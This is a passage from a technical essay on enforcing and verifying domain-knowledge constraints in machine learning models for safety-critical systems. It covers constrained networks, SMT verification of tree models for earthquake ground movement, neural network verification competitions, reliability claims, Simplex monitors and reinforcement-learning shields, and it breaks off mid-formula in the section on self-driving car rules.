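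Raising the weight to 0.1 or more would remove the remaining drop, which is 0.1 − *λ*. But a pair of readings that fell by 0.3 bar would need a weight of at least 0.3, so engineers have to tune the weight to the noise. If they penalise the square of the drop instead, the remaining drop is 0.1/(1 + 2*λ*), which no finite weight reduces to zero.

Even the hard version of the constraint applies at only four temperatures. Joining the fitted values with straight lines gives a curve that never falls, but a wavy curve through the same values could dip between them. The constraint also does not make the values correct. It allows the same pressure at two different temperatures, but in a rigid vessel holding a fixed amount of gas, pressure rises roughly in proportion to absolute temperature.

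### Structures that cannot break the constraint

Engineers can guarantee that the predicted pressure never falls as the temperature rises by restricting the functions the model can represent. A neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums and passes each sum through a simple activation function. If no weight is negative and no activation function ever decreases, a higher temperature cannot lower any intermediate value or the predicted pressure. If the model has other inputs, such as a valve position, only the weights on paths from the temperature to the output must be non-negative. The guarantee holds at every temperature, including those never measured, however badly the training goes.

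A similar structure would repair the diabetes forecasts. Instead of ten separate risks, a model can predict for each year *i* the chance *h*ᵢ that a person who is still healthy develops diabetes in that year. The risk within *n* years is then

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so the risk cannot fall as *n* grows. Convolutional networks, a common type of image model, build in a different kind of knowledge. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, because a pedestrian looks much the same on the left as on the right.

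### Moving an output to the nearest permitted value

A special structure for one kind of constraint usually doesn't help with another. A more general method lets an ordinary network compute a raw output and then replaces it with the nearest permitted one. *Pinet* (2025) defines the corrected output as the point *z* in *C*(*x*) that minimises ‖*z* − *y*‖², where *y* is the raw output and *C*(*x*) is the set of outputs permitted for the input *x*. If two pumps may together deliver at most 10 litres a second and the network proposes 7 and 5, the nearest permitted pair is 6 and 4. The hard constraint on the vessel worked the same way, since (1.35, 1.35) is the nearest pair to (1.4, 1.3) in which the second value is not lower than the first.

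Engineers can add this step to a finished model, but Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *CAffNet* that the result may be worse than necessary. Newer methods therefore include the step during training, so the network learns to allow for it. This can weaken the learning signal. If the step lowers every voltage above 4.2 volts to exactly 4.2, raw outputs of 5 and 6 volts give the same result, and training cannot favour the better one. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes the quality of this signal as under-explored.

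When a model has several constraints, correcting one violation can cause another. Many methods therefore repeat small corrections until the output settles. According to *Pinet*, its outputs always satisfy the constraints by design. Oh, Min and colleagues (2026) object in *SOC-Net* that this is true only once the corrections have converged. A controller with a deadline may have to stop earlier and could then issue an output that violates the constraints.

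Several methods from 2026 avoid this problem for particular kinds of constraint. *CAffNet* handles any number of linear limits like the one on the pumps, even if they change with the input. It computes a point on the boundary of each limit and of each combination of limits, discards the points that break any other limit, and chooses the nearest remaining point. With 20 limits, the number of combinations grows from 1,350 for 3 outputs to more than a million for 20 outputs, so the method is best suited to small problems.

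*SOC-Net* enforces limits on the length of a vector, such as the thrust of a rocket or the sideways force that a robot's foot can apply before it slips. For each constraint, it solves at most one equation with one unknown. If the computer stops solving early, the correction is less accurate, but the output still meets the constraint. Oh and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for every input, even outside the range of the training data, and they found no violations in their tests on friction forces and obstacle avoidance.

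Permitted outputs can also form separate regions. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths hits the obstacle. If the regions have flat sides, *ShardNet* (2026) satisfies such constraints exactly. *HardNet++* (2026) accepts general nonlinear constraints, but satisfies them only to within a tolerance that engineers choose and under certain mathematical conditions.

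In principle, a correct constraint need not reduce accuracy. The proofs for *CAffNet* and *SOC-Net* show, under stated conditions, that the constrained network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints. But both proofs also assume that every input has at least one permitted output. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead and the neighbouring lanes are full, no path obeys all the rules, so the guarantee does not hold in the kind of emergency the rules were meant for.

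### Common-sense rules for road events

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested six image models against rules that any driver would know, and all six failed. The study used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels for its type, actions and location. The researchers added 243 rules about which labels can occur together. Most forbid a pair, such as "red" and "green" for one traffic light. Others require certain labels. For example, anything crossing the road must be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules permit about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

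The researchers kept only rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied. They excluded "pedestrians cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. They also excluded the rule that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once, because some human labels mistakenly marked an object as doing both.

They then trained six leading detectors on the videos without using the rules. More than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever minimum score they required for a label to count. The later manifesto gives the lowest share as 89 percent. All six detectors sometimes labeled a light both red and green, and the more accurate detectors did not necessarily break fewer rules.

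Many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two: together, they require every box to have a type and, unless it is a traffic light, a location. The violation rate also reached 99 percent at the strictest threshold, where detectors assign the fewest labels. The figure therefore does not mean that detectors describe an impossible scene nine times out of ten, although a missing label can also be dangerous.

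Giunchiglia and colleagues next added the rules to the detectors. Penalties based on fuzzy logic often improved accuracy a little, but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. A correction step removed all violations. When it changed as few labels as possible, every detector became slightly less accurate. They then gave each label a weight, higher for labels the detector usually gets right, and searched for the permitted combination that minimized the total weight of the changed labels. This version never lowered accuracy. Such searches can take impractically long, but here they took about a millisecond. The best detector, with both a penalty and a correction, had a mean average precision of 31.8 percent, compared with 30.8 percent without them.

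A permitted combination of labels can still be wrong. If a detector labels a red light as both red and green, the correction may delete "red" and leave "green". The car's planning software then receives a consistent but false report, without the contradiction that would have revealed a fault.

A follow-up, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024), reduced the graphics memory that the penalties require from an estimated 100 gigabytes or more to less than 25. The best penalty raised precision from 26.8 to 30.8 percent when models were trained on a fifth of the labelled data, but with all the data, one penalty added a percentage point and the other two lowered precision. This fits the claim that knowledge helps most where data are scarce. However, the scores are weak evidence about rare failures because they are averaged over all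 kinds of label and were taken when each model performed best during training.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The human labels in *ROAD-R* obeyed every rule, so a detector could in principle have learned the rules from the data. In an older medical case, models learned a misleading pattern from the data. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of its learning programs produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

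*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that decided admissions using the rule that asthma lowers risk might have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not see what other such patterns the networks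 had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where anyone can read the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues revisited the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. They trained and tested it on the records of 14,199 patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. An expert can delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the rest of the model. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early and intensive treatment explains these patterns too.

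Ordinary testing would not have exposed the error. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate, and more records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. The case is therefore a strong argument for domain knowledge, but that knowledge was applied only after somebody had noticed the pattern in a readable model. The manifesto would recommend writing "asthma does not lower the risk" in advance, but nobody had done so, and a team that did not think of pregnancy would not have written a rule about it either.

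*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such repairs and a session in which a physician and machine learning researchers edited the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model gives patients with asthma an average risk, although their risk without hospital care is probably well above average. They also flattened a sudden drop in predicted risk for patients over 100. This edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and caused false alarms for 2 of the 28 patients it affected. For curves that should only rise, the tool uses isotonic regression, as in the vessel example. All seven data scientists who tried the tool on a lending model enjoyed using it, but one worried that anybody could add whatever relationship they wanted. Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

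The asthma pattern is an error only for some uses of the model. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model a good one for health insurance, where the task is to predict outcomes under the care that patients already receive. It needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

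## The case for verifying a trained model against domain knowledge

Engineers can also let a model learn whatever fits the data best, then accept it only if a mathematical check shows that it obeys the constraints over its whole input range. The check covers rare inputs as fully as common ones, so its result does not depend on how often each input will occur in service.

### How a solver looks for a violation

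Formal verification of a constraint takes four steps:

1. The engineer writes the constraint as a formula that must hold for every input in a stated range. For the chemical plant, the formula could be: for every set of readings in the range, if the pressure is above 9 bar, the output is "shut down".
2. The engineer negates the formula. A rule holds for every input unless it fails for at least one, so the negated formula describes an input with a pressure above 9 bar and an output other than "shut down".
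3. A program translates the trained model into formulas that link its inputs to its output.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, receives the negated constraint and the translated model together. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists, in which case the constraint holds throughout the range.

The solver can rule out many inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time. If two of the formulas are *x* + *y* > 10 and *x* < 0, it deduces that *y* exceeds 10 and discards every other value of *y*. Solvers that combine logic and arithmetic in this way are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. When the formulas contain only comparisons and weighted sums, an SMT solver always reaches an answer eventually, though it may take too long to be useful.

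### Models that translate exactly

Each path through a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the groundwater is deeper than 2.5 metres, and ends at a leaf that holds a fixed number. XGBoost and similar methods add up the numbers from many trees, and the model predicts "yes" if the total is positive. Each tree therefore translates exactly into nested if-then-else statements.

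Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives an example in which two small trees predict whether an earthquake will shift the ground at a site. Where the groundwater is deeper than 2.5 metres, the first tree adds −0.1 for shaking below 0.42 g (g is the acceleration of a falling object) and 0.05 for stronger shaking. The second tree adds 0.2 within a kilometre of a river bank or similar edge, and −0.3 farther away. The constraint forbids the model from predicting movement where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.

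The solver searches for a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres and a positive total. A site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, half a kilometre from the bank, with shaking of 0.45 g, scores 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so it is a counterexample. If the second tree added −0.1 near the bank instead of 0.2, the four possible totals would be −0.2, −0.05, −0.4 and −0.25. All are negative, so the solver would prove that the constraint holds for every site.

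Many neural networks also translate exactly into logical constraints. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For input *x* and output *y*, either *x* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0, or *x* ≥ 0 and *y* = *x*. The rest of such a network consists of weighted sums, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that within each combination of cases, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

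A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, which is too many to check one by one. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. For example, a network might compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, with the constraint that the output must not exceed 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the constraint. The tool then splits the range at zero. One term is zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the constraint for every input in the range.

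Smooth activation functions have no exact translation of this kind, but a tool can enclose the curve between straight lines. A proof that covers everything between the lines also holds for the curve. If the lines are too far apart, the tool may reach no answer.

### Ground movement in Christchurch

Kumar applied the method to lateral spreading, in which an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground moves sideways towards a river bank or another free edge. This movement breaks pipes and damages the foundations of bridges and buildings. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground moved by more than 0.3 metres at 42 percent of them. The models predict movement from four features: the depth *w* of the groundwater, the distance *d* to the nearest free edge, the slope *s* of the ground and the strength *a* of the shaking.

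Let *f* be the model's score, which is positive when the model considers movement more likely than not. Kumar wrote four rules:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Water rule | if *w* > 5 m, then *f* ≤ 0 |
| Shaking rule | if *a*₁ ≤ *a*₂ and the other features are equal, then *f*(*a*₁) ≤ *f*(*a*₂) |
| Distance rule | if *d* > 2.5 km and *a* < 0.35 g, then *f* ≤ 0 |
| Flat-ground rule | if *s* < 0.1%, *d* > 2.5 km and *a* < 0.35 g, then *f* ≤ 0 |

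The shaking rule follows from soil physics and applies everywhere. The other three rules depend on thresholds that Kumar set for Christchurch, partly from the same earthquake. For example, the weakest shaking with confirmed movement there was 0.37 g. A model that meets the distance rule also meets the flat-ground rule, because the flat-ground rule covers part of the same region. Kumar included the flat-ground rule to see whether a violation persists where movement is least likely.

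The solver checked two XGBoost models and three additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. In a monotone model, training forces the score to move in only one direction as a given feature increases.

| Model | Test accuracy | Water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
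| XGBoost, monotone in water depth, distance and shaking | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| Additive, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Additive, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| Additive, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

Test accuracy could not have revealed the violations of the distance rule. Only four sites in the data lie in the region the rule covers, and the ground did not move at any of them. A model that got all four wrong would lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy over the whole dataset.

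A much larger test also missed the violation in the unconstrained XGBoost model. Kumar evaluated the model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion artificial sites, about 33 million of them in the region of the distance rule. The search took three minutes and found no violations. The solver found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds, at a distance of 2.501 kilometres. The violations fill a strip about 5 metres wide, on almost level ground, and neighbouring grid points are more than 16 metres apart, so the grid can miss them.

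The narrow strip also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a solver reports violations whether or not they matter. Here the model predicted a 54 percent chance of movement just beyond a threshold an engineer had chosen. The violations of the water rule are more serious. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the same model predicted a 91 percent chance of movement, and it violated the rule at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres.

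An engineer who saw the usual explanation of that 91 percent would probably have accepted it. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among its features, attributed the 91 percent to the distance, the shaking and the slope. It ranked groundwater last, although the groundwater depth is why the prediction breaks the rule. SHAP can still raise suspicions, as it did in an earlier study of the same earthquake, where it showed that a model's predicted risk sometimes fell as the shaking became stronger.

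Kumar also trained 33 variants of the models, and none was more than 80 percent accurate while following all four rules. The comparison tested only the shaking rule, on 120 sampled series of increasing shaking. That is enough to support this finding, because every unconstrained type of model broke the shaking rule on nearly all of the series, and no constrained variant was more than 70.5 percent accurate. The comparison does not show whether any of the less accurate variants follows all four rules.

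The loss of accuracy is large. A model that always answered "no movement" would be right at 58 percent of the sites, and the most compliant model is only about nine points better. But the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites. Shaking varied across the city, and an unconstrained model may have used it partly as a clue to location. Data from a single earthquake cannot show whether it did, but if so, some of the lost accuracy would have been useless in the next earthquake.

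### Verify, fix and verify again

Kumar recommends a loop in which engineers train a model for accuracy, verify it, use the counterexamples to choose a correction, and verify the corrected model. The second check is necessary because a correction may not do everything its designer expects. Monotone constraints made the XGBoost model satisfy the shaking rule, but it still violated the other three. Without the solver, an engineer might have assumed that the model was now consistent with the physics.

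Constraining all four features of the additive model also fixed the distance and flat-ground rules. The water rule still failed by a small margin. At a site 3 metres from the bank with groundwater at 5.003 metres, the model predicted a 50.3 percent chance of movement. A monotone constraint ensures that deeper water never raises the score, but it does not ensure that the score is below zero at any particular depth.

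The remaining violations have a simple remedy, which Kumar mentions as future work. Software could cap the score at zero wherever the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres or the distance rule applies. With these caps, the monotone XGBoost model would satisfy the water, distance and flat-ground rules by construction. The caps would not disturb the shaking rule, because the first applies at every strength of shaking and the second only at the weakest. Accuracy could change only at sites where the caps apply.

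The finding that no verified model meets all four rules therefore reflects the corrections Kumar tried. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the shaking rule. Constraining shaking alone lowered the additive model's accuracy by 9.6 points, while constraining all four features lowered it by 12.9.

The loop is practical only if the checks are fast. Most checks of the XGBoost models took less than a second, but the shaking rule is harder to check because the solver has to compare two sites that differ only in shaking. This took 480 seconds for the monotone model. Kumar found that the solver can instead check each of the 100 trees separately, because a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases. This took 0.6 seconds in total. The shortcut can prove that the model follows the rule but not that it breaks it, since other trees may offset a decrease in one tree. The slowest check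 of an additive model took 22 minutes.

Even 22 minutes is short compared with the time it takes to collect new operating experience. After retraining, a self-driving car may need to drive millions of new miles without a fatality. A proof about the old version does not apply to the new one either, but engineers can repeat the check overnight.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

Neural network verification became a separate field through work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and issues turn advice. A natural requirement is that a network must not report the airspace clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check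 ten such properties. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The same networks are now easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

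The annual competition gives the best picture of what tools can verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting as in the example above, won both times. In 2026 it solved 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. These are some of its results:

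| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
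| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verification tools proved properties of VGG-16 but did not settle many of the properties they checked for transformers 2,000 times smaller, which use operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. The language models in current products are also transformers, and are far larger than any network in the table.

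The property a tool proves matters more than the size of the network. The properties of the component-life networks include domain knowledge, for example that the predicted life must lie in a certain range when the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. By contrast, a typical property for the vision transformers is that the label of one photograph stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof of this covers only that photograph and very small changes to it, and does not show that the label was right. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a formula about pixels, so nobody can use a solver to check whether a network ever misses a pedestrian.

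Researchers have partly worked around this problem by verifying two networks together. In one set of problems, a generator network produces an image of a taxiway from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line and two that vary the surroundings. A second network steers the aircraft from the image. A verification tool can then check the steering over ranges of position and heading, which engineers can reason about. Nine tools solved all 60 problems of this type. But the proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may look different.

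### Knowledge as a test of single outputs

When verifying a model is infeasible, engineers can use domain knowledge to test its outputs one at a time. These checks prove nothing about inputs that have not occurred, but they work with a model of any size and need no human labels.

A street map can serve as a check on a network that labels every pixel of a camera image as road, pavement, building and so on. Software uses the car's position and direction to calculate where the mapped road should appear in the image, then compares this area with the pixels the network labelled as road. Suppose the mapped road covers 50,000 pixels and the network labels 30,000 of them, and no others, as road. The overlap is then 60 percent of the pixels that either the map or the network assigns to the road, and a system that requires 80 percent would flag the image.

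The map may be wrong because of roadworks, or the car may have misjudged its own direction. With a camera that covers 60 degrees in 1,920 pixels, a one-degree error in direction moves the expected road sideways by about 32 pixels. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. The check also covers only what is on the map, which excludes pedestrians.

Engineers can check whether a model's label for an object fits the object's surroundings. *Plants don't walk on the street*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, a German machine learning centre, describes rules for pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. The rules use what is under or behind an object, its distance from other objects, and its colours, since German traffic signs come in official colour combinations. Under one rule, an object standing on a footpath near traffic lights is a pedestrian. Such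 an object could also be a dog, so the researchers treat each rule as true only to a degree and adjust its weight on a training set.

The article reports that the rules made the labelling more robust to natural image disturbances, but gives no figures. The experiments also took object outlines from human annotations instead of finding them automatically, which leaves out the most dangerous case. If a network misses a pedestrian altogether, the rules may have no object to examine.

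Domain knowledge can also expose faults in the data. In a thesis on machine learning in industry, Bachinger uses shape constraints, such as the requirement that one quantity never falls as another rises, both to restrict models during training and to validate sensor data without labels. A check of this kind would pass the sealed vessel's readings from the previous section, because the closest series that never falls was within 0.05 bar of every reading, which is ordinary noise. If the readings were 1.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.9 bar instead, the closest such series would be 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.9, with two readings 0.4 bar away from it. No physically possible pressure curve fits those readings well, so the gauge is probably faulty. A gauge that reads steadily too high would pass this check, because its readings still rise with temperature.

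Bachinger tested the approach on artificial benchmarks and in factories. The system also extracts constraints automatically from data, which saves experts' time but gives up some of the advantage of domain knowledge. For example, automatic extraction from the pneumonia records could have produced the constraint that asthma lowers the risk of death.

### What a proof is worth in a reliability claim

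A proof shows whether a model obeys a constraint, whereas a safety target is a probability of failure. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) connects the two through the probability that a system contains no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. A system without such faults never fails dangerously, so if an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system is free of them, it has at least a 90 percent chance of handling any number of demands without a dangerous failure. To reach the same confidence for 10,000 demands from a failure rate alone, the assessor would have to show that the system fails dangerously on at most about one demand in 100,000.

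Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, use "probability of perfection" to mean the probability that a system will never fail in a specific operating environment. They argue that a claim of perfection can be easier to believe than a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Anyone claiming a rate that low, but not zero, accepts that the system probably has faults and then needs evidence that those faults almost never cause a failure. A claim of perfection can rest on the design being simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

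The probability of perfection is not sufficient by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo consider flight software that has a 90 percent chance of being free of catastrophic faults, but would fail on 1 percent of flights if it had one. Passengers would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 on the first flight, which is unacceptable. Some testing is needed to rule out faults that cause failures this often, but far less than directly demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would require.

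Let *P* be the probability of perfection, and suppose that an imperfect system fails on each demand with probability *q*. After *m* demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another *n* is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*m*+*n*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*m*].

As in the conservative calculation for self-driving cars, the assessor takes the least favourable value of *q*. This is an intermediate value, because a large *q* would have caused a failure in the test and a tiny one is unlikely to cause one later. With *P* = 0.9, 1,000 successful tests and 100 future demands, the worst value of *q* is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of surviving all 100 demands is 99.6 percent. An observer with no prior belief would put that chance at 91 percent after the same tests. A single failure, however, reduces the probability of perfection to zero.

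For a learned model, a proof supports such a claim only for the faults that the specification describes. The most compliant Christchurch model provably never breaks three of its rules, yet it was wrong at a third of the test sites. The plant's shutdown function is a better candidate for proof. If "above 9 bar, shut down" covers every dangerous state, proving that the model follows this rule excludes nearly every fault that assessors care about. The proof does not cover any runaway reaction that does damage before the pressure rises.

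Even within its class of faults, the claim can fail in three ways:

- **The proof may be wrong.** Verification tools contain bugs, and many of them assume exact arithmetic although networks run on rounded numbers. Kumar had to round the thresholds in the trees exactly as XGBoost does, and ran every counterexample through the real model. A false proof has no such quick test.
- **The specification may be wrong or incomplete.** A threshold may be too high, or a rule may be missing.
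- **The verified model may not match the real system.** The software in service may be a different version, a sensor may fail, or an input may fall outside the verified range. The Christchurch proofs, for example, do not apply to shaking above 0.57 g.

If an assessor puts these three probabilities at 1, 3 and 2 percent, the chance that at least one of the errors is present is at most 6 percent, so the probability that the class of faults is absent is at least 94 percent. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the three figures are hard to justify.

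The competition provides some evidence about the first. Its organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked as wrong and 3,164 as correct. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 marked as wrong. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

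These counts probably understate the number of false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. False proofs would be hard to notice in that set, because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

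Figures for the second and third errors would have to come from the record of similar systems, and Strigini and Povyakalo concede that such evidence is not widely available.

A probability of perfection is especially useful for a simple backup. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for two protection systems, either of which can prevent the accident. The complex one fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and the simple one has a probability *r* of being imperfect. Under a condition on how the two are related, the probability that both fail on a random demand is at most *p* × *r*, even if an imperfect backup fails whenever the complex one does. The plant's classifier misses 1 percent of demands, and the loss limit allows 0.05 percent. With a backup that has at least a 95 percent chance of being perfect, the plant would meet its limit without any improvement to the classifier.

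## The case for restricting the model's role instead

In the chemical plant, a simple backup could make up for a classifier that was not good enough by itself. Some engineers want to take this approach in every safety-critical system that uses a learned model. They would put the domain knowledge in a separate safety monitor that can override the model, or keep the model out of the critical function, instead of trying to prove that the model is good.

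### A complex controller and a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on critical systems and to update control software during operation. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which nobody has shown to be safe and which may be a learned model;
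- a safe controller, simple enough to verify;
- a monitor, which contains the switching logic and transfers control to the safe controller when necessary.

Suppose a learned controller sets the heating of a reactor that must not exceed 150 °C. The monitor checks the temperature once a second and, when necessary, switches to the safe controller, which turns the heating off and the cooling fully on. After the switch, the temperature rises by at most another 6 degrees. No command can raise it by more than half a degree between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as a reading exceeds 143.5 °C. At exactly 143.5 °C, the learned controller can act for one more second, and the safe controller can still keep the reactor within its limit.

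*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats the asymmetry between the safe and learned controllers as fundamental to Simplex. The safe controller makes no product and only has to maintain or recover safety. The learned controller adds capability but has no final authority, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the safety proof.

The proof depends on the temperature rising by no more than 6 degrees after the monitor switches to the safe controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the main constraint on the switching logic as knowledge of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent harm. If the engineers can prove only a 20-degree limit on the rise, the monitor must switch at 129.5 °C, and the plant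 loses much of its useful range. If the cooling pipes clog and the true rise is 8 degrees, the reactor can reach 152 °C even though the software works as designed.

Engineers can calculate the switching condition in advance, which takes little computing time but can make the condition very cautious. They can also have the monitor calculate during operation which states the system could reach next. This follows the actual situation more closely, but the calculation has to finish before the next command is due.

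### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. On real equipment, the trials can be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues therefore put a "shield" between the agent and its environment to block dangerous actions during and after training.

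Engineers write the shield's rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must eventually visit the break room. A shield of this type handles only rules that forbid something, because a violation of such a rule occurs at a definite moment. It could therefore enforce the rule about the conference room but not the other two, since a robot that has not yet made a required visit may still make it.

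A program computes the shield in advance by treating control as a game. In each round, the environment can make any move the engineers' model of it allows, and the system then chooses an action. A state is safe if the system can keep obeying the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that lead to safe states.

The shield therefore has to check further ahead than the next state. Suppose a water tank must never hold less than 1 litre, up to 2 litres flow out each second, and the inlet valve must stay closed for three seconds once it closes. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the tank still holds at least 1 litre a second later, but it can run dry before the valve reopens. Three seconds of outflow can take 6 litres, so the shield forbids closing the valve below 7 litres.

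Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. In both places it interferes as little as possible, so the agent can still optimize for speed, comfort or economy within the rules.

The program that computes the shield never examines the agent, so the size of the agent's neural network doesn't affect that computation, though it can make it infeasible to verify the network itself. The amount of computation depends on the rules and on the model of the environment, which can be coarse but must allow for everything the real environment can do. For example, the shield's threshold of 7 litres is too low if 3 litres a second can flow out of the tank.

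In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the environment model and computes the shield once, before training. The environments are small simulated grids, one with a slippery cliff above lava and one with a pursuer. A chemical plant has no program that fully describes it, so engineers would have to build the model from their own knowledge of the plant.

### A safe following distance

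In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by miles driven, which would have to start again after every change to the planning software. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

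For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the minimum distance between a follower and a leader in the same lane is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*ₗ² / (2*b*ₗ),

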